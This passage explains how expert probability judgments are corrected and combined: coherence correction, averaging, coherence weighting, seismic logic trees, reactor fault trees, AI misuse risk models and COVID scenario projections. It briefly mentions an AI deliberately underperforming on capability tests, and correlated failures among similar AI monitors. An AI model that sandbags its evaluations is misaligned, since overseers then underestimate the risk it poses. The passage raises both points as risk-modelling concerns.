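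Correcting R4's answers by plain least squares can make them less accurate, so conditional answers need their own scoring rule. De Finetti scored a conditional forecast only when its condition was met. Under that rule, the coherent answers 0.802 for P(A), 0.085 for P(D|A) and 0.068 for P(D) lower R4's total penalty in every outcome, from 1.753 to 1.745 if AGI causes a catastrophe, from 0.053 to 0.051 if it arrives safely, and from 0.650 to 0.648 if it never arrives. These gains are small, even though R4's two estimates of P(D) differed by a factor of 2.5.

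Averaging has a similar guarantee. The squared penalty of an average forecast is always lower than the average penalty of the individual forecasts, by exactly the variance of those forecasts, whether or not the forecasters know anything about AGI. For the P(D) values of R1, R2 and R4, with R4's corrected, averaging reduces the penalty by 0.010 on a single question.

### Correcting and averaging in practice

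When researchers correct incoherent answers by least squares and use the Brier score, the theorem guarantees that the corrected answers will score better for plain events, so experiments measure how much better. In an early experiment, reported in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) asked college students for the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students answered coherently, and the nearest coherent answers were reliably more accurate than the originals.

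Osherson and Vardi then tested CAP on forecasts about stocks. Correcting each person's answers separately improved accuracy, and combining the whole panel's answers improved it further. In the paper that introduced the small-group shortcut to CAP, Predd and colleagues repeated the comparison on those forecasts and on four other panels. Every participant judged 10 basic events and 24 combinations. The table gives the average Brier score per forecast, where lower is better.

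| Panel | Raw | Each person corrected | Plain average | CAP on whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 business students, stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| 31 students, economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| 29 basketball fans, first game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| 36 basketball fans, second game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| 17 Houston homeowners, house prices and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

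Across the five panels, correcting each person lowers the mean score by 13%, plain averaging lowers it by 16%, and CAP, which does both, lowers it by 22% because the two gains overlap. CAP's extra benefit over plain averaging is 3% to 7% on four panels and 14% on the stock forecasts. The stock questions combined 30 basic events instead of 10, so fewer people would have judged the same combination, which probably made plain averaging less effective. The shortcut lost almost no accuracy, since correcting each business student exactly would have given 0.272 instead of 0.273.

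These improvements are real, but they started from a low level. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than the business students and the homeowners scored either before or after correcting their own answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from making overconfident answers less extreme.

Predd and colleagues also calculated the slope, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. It is the average probability given to the first group minus the average given to the second. The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement in slope, and plain averaging leaves it unchanged, but correcting each person's answers raised it on all five panels, from a mean of 0.125 to 0.169. Applying CAP to the whole panel gave a slightly lower mean of 0.158.

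### A test with random numbers

One experiment shows that correction can look impressive even when people know very little. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to. The analysts received each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues, such as how many of its members were employed or spoke a certain language. Half of them used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence technique, but it didn't improve their accuracy.

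The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% among analysts who used the technique and 154% among the others. When the same analysts judged only whether the person came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to about 100%. Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy as the average absolute distance from 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, the answers Bayes' rule gives if the clues are independent within each tribe.

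| Answers | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Analysts, raw | 0.23 |
| Analysts, corrected | 0.15 |
| All 50 analysts, corrected and averaged | 0.09 |
| Random numbers, raw | 0.33 |
| Random numbers, corrected | 0.21 |

Correction lowered the analysts' error by 35%, but it also lowered the error of random numbers by 36%. When four answers add up to far more than 100%, almost any method of shrinking them will help. Dividing each answer by the total gave an error of 0.13, slightly lower than CAP's. Ignoring the clues and giving every tribe 25% would have given an error of 0.135, lower than the average analyst's error after CAP correction.

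Averaging also reduced the error of random answers about as much as it reduced the error of the analysts' answers. But it steadily improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from the analysts, so their answers did contain some information, which averaging helped recover. The study has only one set of correct answers, which were calculated rather than observed, so its exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously.

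### Giving coherent people more weight

Correction uses incoherence to repair a person's answers. Coherence weighting also uses it to decide how much to trust that person. A common formula gives each person a weight of

e^(−β × distance from their answers to the nearest coherent ones)

so a perfectly coherent person has a weight of 1. The analyst chooses β. At zero everyone counts equally, and at a high value almost all the weight goes to the most coherent people.

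Research on whether coherent people are also accurate has had mixed results. Early studies found no consistent link, but they were small and measured coherence and accuracy in ways that were hard to compare. More recent work found a link in forecasts of a baseball championship and found that superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters.

The largest test of weighting used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) found that weighting people by either of two credibility measures made CAP significantly more accurate. In two smaller experiments, reported in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) combined correction with weighting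 and improved on a plain average by up to 30%.

That 30% mixes the two methods. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) separated them by reanalysing the same data with correction applied to both the weighted and unweighted averages. In the data, 58 psychology students had judged statements on 60 topics. For one topic, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. At best, weighting alone lowered the mean absolute error by 21.4%. Plain averaging can't lower that measure when every true answer is 0 or 1, so the comparison also leaves out the benefit of averaging.

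Weighting worked better when about 60 other questions separated the related statements than when they appeared together. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will say 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for either of them, even without remembering their earlier answers. A guesser who can't remember their earlier answers will probably contradict them, so coherence helped to identify the people who knew the answer. When the statements appeared together, guessers could make their numbers add up.

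This explanation also accounts for the small gains Collins and colleagues found when they weighted people on each topic by their coherence on the other 59. The gains were close to nothing when the related statements appeared together. Knowing about the moon landing makes someone coherent about it, but reveals little about their knowledge of other topics.

### When weighting fails

Someone who knows nothing might give 50% to both "Armstrong was first" and "Armstrong wasn't first". Those answers are coherent, so they would receive full weight. Karvetski and colleagues used the extra questions to address this problem. If the same person also gives 50% to Aldrin and 50% to "Armstrong or Aldrin", the answers are incoherent, because the probability of "Armstrong or Aldrin" should be the sum of the probabilities for each man. Leaving the first pair of answers out of the incoherence measure made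 the weighted average more accurate.

The same problem appeared in the second data set that Collins and colleagues reanalysed. Its 2,858 participants received some statistics about two turtle species and had to work out others, including conditional probabilities. Weighting lowered the error by 38% in the best case. But four participants answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent. With very strong weights, accuracy fell in one version of the task as the simulated group grew from 25 people to 100, because a larger group was more likely to include one of the four. Moderate weights were safer in large groups.

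The 38% is also weak evidence about forecasting. The turtle questions gave people all the information they needed, and the correct answers followed from Bayes' rule, so the task mostly measured whether people followed the rules of probability. The intelligence analysts had all the relevant information too, and for them weighting did slightly worse than a plain average of the corrected answers. Mandel and colleagues suggest that correction had already captured most of the possible benefit, and that weighting helps more when coherence indicates who knows the facts.

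### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Language models are convenient subjects for this research because they can answer thousands of related questions. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using logical checks to find mistakes in AI systems whose answers people can't easily verify. Among other contradictions, they found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sports record would get worse over time, which is impossible.

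Paleka and colleagues score incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. After the forecast questions were resolved, they compared several AI forecasters' incoherence scores with their accuracy. The more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. Consistency is therefore a useful early signal for comparing models, because researchers can measure it before the questions are resolved.

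Making a particular model more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it much more accurate, because a more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting, with neither causing the other. For plain events, the theorem guarantees that moving a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones will lower its total squared error, but the guaranteed gain is negligible if the contradictions are only a point or two wide. Training a model to be consistent could also backfire in the same way as weighting the students did, since answering 50% to every question and its opposite passes the simplest check. Paleka and colleagues also released a set of questions that resolve in 2028, which will allow a longer-term test of the link between consistency and accuracy.

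### Do these results apply to the risk from AGI?

The theorem applies to any event, including one that nobody will score, but its guarantee is weakest where the probabilities are small. Suppose someone gives human extinction from AI a 5% chance and extinction from any cause a 3% chance. CAP moves both to 4%, which improves the total Brier score by 0.0002. A government might care a great deal about the difference between 3% and 5%, but that difference has little effect on squared error. For a panel on AGI, the main reason to correct contradictions is that readers need consistent figures, with greater accuracy as a small added benefit.

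Averaging probably carries over better, because its guarantee depends on how much people disagree, and AI experts disagree widely. But it can't remove an error they share, such as one that comes from wrong arguments they have all read. Basketball fans and business students share errors too, but their forecasts were resolved within months, so researchers could see how far off they were.

Coherence weighting carries over least well to forecasts about AGI. It worked on the question of who first walked on the moon because some people knew the answer, but nobody knows whether AGI will cause a catastrophe. In the general-knowledge data, strong weights often selected people who were both coherent and certain, and those people were usually right. On an AGI panel, the same weights would favour someone who answered 100% to every question, and there is no evidence that such people are usually right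 about AGI.

Weighting by coherence also rewards people for skipping questions. R1 answered only two of the example panel's three questions, and answers about P(A) and P(D|A) can't contradict each other. R4 answered all three, and the extra answer exposed an inconsistency that lowers R4's weight. Averaging the P(D) of R1, R2 and R4 with equal weights gives 12.8%. With a β of 10 in the formula above, R4's weight falls to 0.63 and the estimate rises to 13.7%. With a β of 100, R4 has almost no weight and the estimate is 16.0%, a quarter higher than with equal weights.

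## How do seismic hazard and reactor safety studies combine expert judgments?

Seismologists and reactor engineers ask experts to judge the parts of a risk, each conditional on the parts before it, and rarely ask for the overall risk. The analyst uses a diagram to work out what to multiply and what to add. R4's contradiction can't arise in such a study, because nobody gives a separate P(D). However, this also leaves the analyst with no direct judgment to check the calculated total against.

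### A logic tree, step by step

A seismic hazard study produces a hazard curve, which shows how often the shaking at a site is expected to exceed each level of strength. The curve already allows for chance in when earthquakes occur. But experts also disagree about which scientific models to use, and each choice of models gives a different curve. A logic tree lays out these choices as branches and gives each one a weight. OpenQuake's *Logic Trees*, part of the manual for a seismic hazard program, traces the idea to a 1984 proposal by Kulkarni and others.

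Suppose experts have to judge two questions for a study. The first is whether large earthquakes happen only on a known fault or anywhere in the surrounding zone. The experts give the fault model a weight of 0.6 and the zone model 0.4. The second is whether shaking fades quickly or slowly with distance. The fast-fading model was built from shallow earthquakes like those on the fault, so the experts give it a weight of 0.7 if the fault model is correct but only 0.4 if the zone model is correct.

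The analyst multiplies the weights along each path, so the first path gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The analyst then runs the whole hazard calculation once per path. The invented frequencies below show how many times in 10,000 years the shaking would exceed a given acceleration, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity.

| Path | Weight | Above 0.2 g | Above 0.4 g | Above 0.6 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, fast fading | 0.42 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
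| Fault, slow fading | 0.18 | 15 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Zone, fast fading | 0.16 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Zone, slow fading | 0.24 | 30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Weighted mean | | 15.2 | 2.25 | 0.57 |

Shaking above 0.4 g has a mean frequency of about once in 4,400 years, but the four curves range from once in 20,000 years to once in 1,700. The path with the highest frequency has 24% of the weight but contributes 47% of the mean at 0.2 g and 75% at 0.6 g, so the mean depends more on a pessimistic minority view as the shaking becomes rarer. At 0.4 g, the mean is higher than three of the four curves, and the weighted median is only about once in 6,700 years. Some seismologists therefore describe the hazard by its percentiles, while others use the mean.

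The fast-fading model has an overall weight of 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58. If the analyst used 0.58 on both branches instead of the conditional weights, the mean at 0.4 g would fall from 2.25 to 2.03, because of the same covariance that makes it wrong to multiply a panel's average answers.

A logic tree can represent the example panel, with one equally weighted branch for each of R1, R2 and R4, using R4's first two answers. The branch values for P(D) are 27%, 5% and 4%, and their mean is 12%. A seismologist would publish all four numbers so that readers can see the spread as well as the mean.

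### Are the weights probabilities?

The calculation treats the weights as probabilities, which requires the branches to be mutually exclusive (no two can be right at once) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must be right). Bommer and Scherbaum warned in 2008 that real branches may be neither. Models of ground shaking often share much of their data and give similar answers, and the best model may not exist yet.

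Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is a problem only if a weight is the probability that a model is true. Models are never true, but some are better than others, and a weight can be the probability that a model is the best of those in the tree. Weights defined this way can sum to one, since exactly one model is the best (ignoring ties). But the best of four models may still be badly wrong, and then the spread of the curves understates how much the experts don't know.

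Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn argued in 2011 that weights aren't probabilities just because they sum to one. Experts often score each model for quality, and the analyst then divides each score by the total. Suppose an expert gives the best model 9 out of 10 and every rival 3. The best model's weight is 0.75 with one rival but 0.25 with nine, although the expert's opinion of it hasn't changed. As models are added, the weights even out and the experts' scores hardly affect the final curve, which an analyst could mistake for a robust result. Near-copies also distort the weights. If two equally good models have weights of 0.5 each, adding a near-copy of the second and scoring all three equally gives the second model and its copy two-thirds of the weight.

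Runge and colleagues built an interactive tool in 2013 that catches such problems while the expert is still answering. The expert compares a few models at a time, and the program picks the next comparison to be as informative as possible. It produces logically consistent weights and a measure of confidence, which is lower if the expert's answers conflicted. Suppose an expert says model X is twice as likely to be the best as Y, Y twice as likely as Z, and X twice as likely as Z. The first two answers imply that X is four times as likely as Z. One simple way to reconcile the answers is to spread the contradiction evenly over the three ratios, which gives weights of 0.49 for X, 0.31 for Y and 0.20 for Z. The software for the conditional trees survey of AI risk ran a simpler check of the same kind.

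Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014), in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, think the logic tree has conceptual and practical drawbacks. They propose an ensemble instead, which treats the available models as a sample from a wider range of possible ones. This leaves some probability for models nobody has proposed, but the analyst has to assume the shape of the distribution over that range.

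### Who evaluates and who integrates

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute each ran a large study to estimate the seismic hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The studies' mean hazard estimates differed significantly, and so did the judgments of experts within each study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts.

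The committee published its guidance in 1997 as *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, and Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) summarised it in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*. They concluded that studies disagree more often because they handle experts differently than because they differ technically. In earlier studies, the same person might have to defend a favourite model, judge everyone's models and speak for the whole field, without knowing which role took priority.

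The SSHAC process defines separate roles. Proponents argue for particular models, and resource experts explain the data. Evaluators question both and judge the models impartially, including any they built themselves. Integrators then turn the evaluation into a weighted logic tree. In most studies, one team both evaluates and integrates. In the most elaborate studies, separate experts or teams make their own evaluations, and a facilitator runs the discussions and is responsible for the combined result. Independent reviewers follow the work from start to finish.

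Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus. Experts may all believe the same model, or all hold the same probability distribution. They may agree only that a combined distribution represents their group, or that it represents the wider scientific community. The committee aimed for the fourth kind and considered it potentially the easiest to reach. Experts with different views about earthquakes can still agree on the range of views among informed seismologists.

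A vote among five experts would depend heavily on who was invited, so the process doesn't use one. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest Mercalli intensity, which means total destruction, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. Suppose the other four panelists had put the probability at 1%. Equal weights would give 20.8%. But if the panel agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would take the extreme view, the facilitator can give it a weight of 0.01, and the result is 2%.

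The current guidance, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), is stricter. It sets the goal as the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its upper and lower limits. The team gives no weight to an interpretation it finds indefensible, so the lone seismologist's view would drop out and leave 1%. The team must explain in writing why it excluded a model. It must also look beyond published models, which may not cover the full range of possibilities.

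NRC concedes that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range, so confidence has to come from the process and its reviewers. The guidelines therefore include suggestions for limiting bias, such as presenting early hazard results only as relative levels of shaking so that experts don't become attached to a particular answer.

AI risk panels could easily copy the separation of roles. Most AI surveys ask people only for their own opinions, and adding a second question about the spread of informed opinion would take little effort. The rule about defensible views would be harder to copy. Seismologists share enough methods and data to agree that some models are indefensible, whereas some AI experts consider a 99% risk of catastrophe indefensible and others would say the same of a risk near zero. An integrator who excluded either view would largely determine the result.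 The older approach of weighting a view by how common it is seems safer for AI, and surveys of thousands of researchers already provide rough data on how common each view is.

### Event trees and fault trees

The branches of a logic tree represent competing descriptions of the world. Reactor engineers also use trees whose branches represent possible events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of two kinds of these trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

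An event tree starts with a mishap and works forward. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once every 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 a year. The next branch is whether the emergency power also fails. If it does, the operators have a 0.2 probability of failing to restore power before the batteries run out, which would damage the reactor core. One respondent's P(A) and P(D|A) also form a small event tree, whose branches are whether AGI arrives and, if it does, whether it causes a catastrophe.

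A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to its causes. In this invented plant, emergency power fails if both diesel generators fail or their shared fuel is contaminated. If each generator has a 3% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. The chance of contaminated fuel is 0.0006, so the chance that emergency power fails is about 0.0015. The event tree then gives a core damage frequency of 0.05 × 0.0015 × 0.2 = 0.000015 per year, or about once in 67,000 years.

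### Two parts with one uncertain failure rate

George Apostolakis, who later served on the seismic committee, and Stan Kaplan pointed out in 1981 that this calculation can go wrong even when the parts really do fail independently. The two generators are the same model, so they have the same failure probability, and the engineers aren't sure what it is. Suppose they are 80% confident that it is 1% and otherwise think it is 11%. The average is 3%, as before. But the chance that both generators fail is

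0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.11² = 0.0025

which is 2.8 times the 0.0009 from squaring the average. With three identical generators, the correct probability is ten times the cube of the average. The frequency of core damage in the example rises to about once in 32,000 years.

Contaminated fuel is a physical cause that disables both generators, so an engineer can include it in the fault tree. The shared failure rate doesn't appear there, because that connection lies in what the engineers know. If they learned that one generator was unreliable, they would expect the same of the other. A simulation can account for this by sampling one failure rate per run and using it for both generators. Sampling a separate rate for each underestimates the risk, and adding detail to the program doesn't correct this.

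The error is largest where safety depends on several copies of the same component. If a company relied on three similar AI systems to catch a dangerous action, and nobody knew how reliable that type of system was, multiplying three average failure rates would make the arrangement look much safer than it is.

### How NUREG-1150 combined its experts

NUREG-1150, which the NRC published in its final form in 1990, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. Failure records could show how often pumps and valves fail, but no plant had records of what happens when molten fuel breaks through a reactor vessel. The study used panels of experts for questions like that. The experts were trained in giving probabilities, discussed the evidence together, prepared their own analyses, and then gave their probability distributions in individual interviews.

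Experts answered conditional questions, such as how far the pressure in the containment building would rise given that the vessel had failed while its contents were under high pressure. The event tree supplied the probability of that failure. Experts on containment didn't need an opinion about how often generators fail, just as an AI expert like R3 can judge the danger of AGI without having a timeline.

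The study averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, which is a linear pool. Averaging distributions preserves disagreement that averaging best guesses would hide. Suppose one expert is sure that the pressure will rise by 2 to 4 atmospheres, another is sure that it will rise by 6 to 8, and the building fails if the rise exceeds 5. The averaged distribution gives a 50% chance of failure. Averaging the best guesses, 3 and 7, gives a rise of 5, which both experts consider impossible. A computer then drew around 200 sets of values from the distributions and calculated the risk for each, so the study could report the spread of the risk estimates as well as their mean.

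NUREG-1150 calculated earthquake risk separately with the Livermore and the industry hazard studies and published both results. At the Surry plant in Virginia, the mean frequency of core damage from earthquakes was roughly five times as high with the Livermore curves as with the industry curves.

### Should better forecasters count for more?

Roger Cooke's method, which he calls the classical model, weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. Experts typically give three numbers for each quantity: a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 95% chance of being too high. About one true answer in ten should then fall outside an expert's range.

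The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from the expected pattern at least as much as this one did. If there are ten questions and the true answers fall evenly above and below the expert's middle values, an expert whose ranges miss two of the answers scores 0.83, one whose ranges miss four scores 0.10, and one whose ranges miss six scores 0.002. The method multiplies this score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges, and usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores vary so much more than informativeness scores that an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

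Tests of the method have to use questions that weren't used to set the weights. Robert Clemen ran such a test on 14 studies in 2008, and performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, which could easily be luck. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reported a larger test in which performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, a result that is hard to explain by chance. This is better evidence than there is for weighting people by their coherence.

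The seismic committee preferred equal weights. Budnitz and colleagues say that these make sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Independence is unrealistic for people who have read the same papers. The SSHAC process therefore tries to make the experts equally informed by giving them all the same data and having them challenge one another's reasoning. This process is the justification for equal weights, so someone who averages strangers' answers to a questionnaire can't justify them in the same way.

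For AI, test questions about next year's benchmark scores or company revenues would be easy to write. They would show which experts are overconfident, which is useful because overconfidence probably carries over from one topic to another. They would be much less useful for identifying who understands how an AGI catastrophe might happen. Performance weights therefore seem reasonable for timelines and the early steps of a risk model. Equal weights are easier to defend for the last steps, mainly because there is nothing to test experts on.

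### What AI risk modelling has borrowed

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply these tools to AI misuse in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and have tested them mostly on cyberattacks. They choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a certain kind of company, and multiply together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the attack's steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. They first estimate the risk without AI, then how much AI adds.

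Small changes to the inputs of such a model can have a large combined effect because the inputs are multiplied together. Suppose 200 groups each make five attempts a year, each attempt has three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 300, the attempts per group to six and the probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.15, the expected damage rises to $162 million, about four times as much, although no single input has risen by more than half.

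The experts give their estimates through the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). They answer alone, discuss the answers as a group, and revise them in private. The analyst then combines the revised answers. For each quantity, the experts give, in order, the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence. Unlike SSHAC evaluators, they are asked only for their own views.

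Each answer is also conditional on what the AI can do. An expert might be told the hardest programming task an AI can reliably solve, and then estimate the chance that criminals using that AI could write a particular kind of malware. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from test scores to risk, which analysts can use to update the estimate for a new AI system without consulting the experts again. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

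To combine the answers, a simulation picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that person's distributions, then repeats this many times. It keeps each person's answers together, unlike the simulation behind the 1.6% estimate of AGI risk.

Connections between one expert's answers to different questions are harder to preserve. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should draw more attackers. Suppose an expert thinks there will be either 100 attackers with a 2% success rate or 300 with a 6% rate, with equal probability, and each attacks once. The expected number of successes is 10, but sampling the number of attackers and the success rate independently gives 8. This is a version of Apostolakis and Kaplan's problem, since both quantities depend on the same unknown, the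 capability of AI.

The methodology has had some small tests. The researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch bad errors, though it doesn't show that the other nine numbers were right. The researchers also used language models as experts. The models' estimates from two similar benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, but the models were more pessimistic than human experts about how much a high-scoring AI would help attackers. Agreement between two estimates from the same model is weak evidence of accuracy, since both can contain the same mistake.

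### Problems that AI doesn't share with reactors

Engineers design a reactor's parts and can test them separately. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that developers have no comparable design for an AI system, whose internal structure comes from training. They also find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

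Jackson and colleagues report the problems that 22 experts discussed at a workshop on AI risk models. Most current models assume that their quantities are independent, which is rarely justified, according to the report. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so several steps of an attack become easier together. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work because somebody has to guess a number for each pair of quantities that might be correlated, and five quantities have 10 pairs while ten have 45. This is a good reason to keep models short and to ask about a shared cause, such as the AI's overall ability, instead of every pair.

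Another difficulty is that a model of a few chosen scenarios leaves out all the others, so its total is often best read as a lower bound. A lower bound may be enough to compare two defences, but not to certify that a risk is below a legal limit. A single mistake in the inputs can also make the total too low. If testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, or the AI deliberately underperforms, every scenario that relies on those tests will understate the risk.

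The largest difference from AI risk may be that seismologists can check their estimates against records, at least for the more frequent levels of shaking. If shaking of a certain strength should occur once in 500 years at each site, then 100 widely separated sites should record about ten cases in 50 years. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. The workshop report suggests testing individual steps toward a catastrophe instead, for example by measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI helps novices with one stage of an attack.

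The report also recommends building several models with different structures and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the same defence first, and a government choosing between defences could act on that ranking.

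## How do pandemic studies use conditional forecasts?

Epidemics move fast enough for researchers to check a conditional forecast within months. Pandemic researchers also call an unconditional probability a "forecast" and a conditional one a "scenario projection". A scenario projection gives the probability of an event under stated assumptions, for example that a new variant spreads and few people get boosters.

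### Four scenarios at a time

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has combined projections from academic and government modelling teams since December 2020. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) evaluates the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios. The organisers usually picked two uncertain quantities, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a variant, set a high and a low level for each, and used the four combinations as the scenarios. Between four and nine teams then projected weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths under every scenario, for 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

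Within each scenario, the hub combined the models with a linear pool. From the fourth round on, it left out the highest and lowest values before averaging. It chose a linear pool because it regarded the models as competing hypotheses and wanted to preserve their disagreement, much as NUREG-1150 did with its reactor experts.

The result is four conditional probabilities. Combining them into an overall forecast requires an estimate of how likely each scenario is. The invented numbers below concern the chance that weekly hospital admissions pass 50,000 this winter.

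| Scenario | Chance of passing 50,000 | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new variant, high uptake | 5% | 0.28 | 1.4% |
| No new variant, low uptake | 15% | 0.42 | 6.3% |
| New variant, high uptake | 40% | 0.12 | 4.8% |
| New variant, low uptake | 70% | 0.18 | 12.6% |
| Total | | 1.00 | 25.1% |

The weights assume a 30% chance of a new variant and, independently, a 60% chance of low uptake. A simple average of the four scenarios would give 32.5%. But a new variant might frighten people into getting boosters. Weights of 0.19, 0.51, 0.21 and 0.09 would reflect that, keep the 30% and 60% chances, and lower the total to 23.3%.

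These totals assume that one of the four scenarios comes true. But variants that the scenarios hadn't anticipated overtook 7 of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The hub also needed about five weeks to get from a final set of scenarios to published results, and it cancelled one round because Omicron emerged in the meantime. Given that record, a modeller might reasonably give "none of these" a weight of 0.5 in a projection that runs for many months. The four scenarios in the table would then contribute 12.6%, and the overall chance could be anywhere from 13% to 63%.

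The hub had a good reason to publish its scenarios without weights, since some of them describe decisions. One round looked at vaccinating children. An official deciding whether to authorise the vaccine needs to know how much difference it would make, and has no use for a probability of their own choice. (That is a causal question, so the answer may not be the conditional probability that the product rule needs.)

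### Scoring a projection afterwards

A projection can miss because the scenario didn't happen or because the models were wrong. To separate these causes, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they scored the scenario whose assumptions came closest to reality, or two scenarios if they couldn't choose between them. This resembles de Finetti's rule for scoring conditional forecasts, except that real vaccine uptake never exactly matches a scenario, so someone has to judge which one was close enough.

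The hub's 95% ranges contained the true number of cases only 79% of the time, but the typical single model's ranges did so only 40% of the time. The pooled projections also scored much better than a simple model in which cases stay at their current level. They scored worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which is unsurprising because those forecasts could use more recent data. Increases were the hardest to predict. The pool's median projection correctly identified only 24% of them, although that is when hospitals most need a warning.

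If the models were good, the projections for the most realistic scenarios should have scored best, and they did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a projection for a less realistic scenario scored best, partly by luck, presumably because errors in its assumptions and its model cancelled out. For the Delta variant, two rounds assumed roughly the right transmissibility, but their projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. A conditional forecast can therefore fail even when its condition is met, because the outcome also depends on many things the condition doesn't specify.

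### Expert judgment in early 2020

At the start of the pandemic there was too little data for most models, so researchers asked experts for predictions. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 41 infectious disease modellers 13 times between February and May 2020 and combined their predictions in an equally weighted linear pool. Across five surveys, the pool's median for US deaths by the end of the year ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The eventual count, 336,802, was higher than all five medians but fell within the pool's range every time. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pool gave about a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths.

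Individual experts were less cautious. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts' median forecast for UK deaths by the end of the year was 30,000, and the official count reached 75,346. For each of four questions, people also gave a range that they were 75% sure contained the answer, so well-calibrated people's ranges would have contained about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average and the public's 0.5. A linear pool partly compensates for this overconfidence, because averaging narrow distributions centred in different places produces a wider one.

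McAndrew and Reich also asked for conditional forecasts of daily COVID-19 cases in three states, three to five weeks ahead. The last column below gives approximate values derived from the errors they report.

| State | If it loosened restrictions | If it did not | Actual daily cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 1,044 | 487 | 600 |
| Texas | 1,358 | 825 | 1,800 |
| Washington | 554 | 332 | 315 |

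They judged that Texas had loosened its restrictions and that the "did not" forecast was closer to what happened in the other two states. On that basis, the forecasts for the right scenarios were off by 18%, 23% and 5%, and those for the wrong scenarios by 75%, 54% and 76%.

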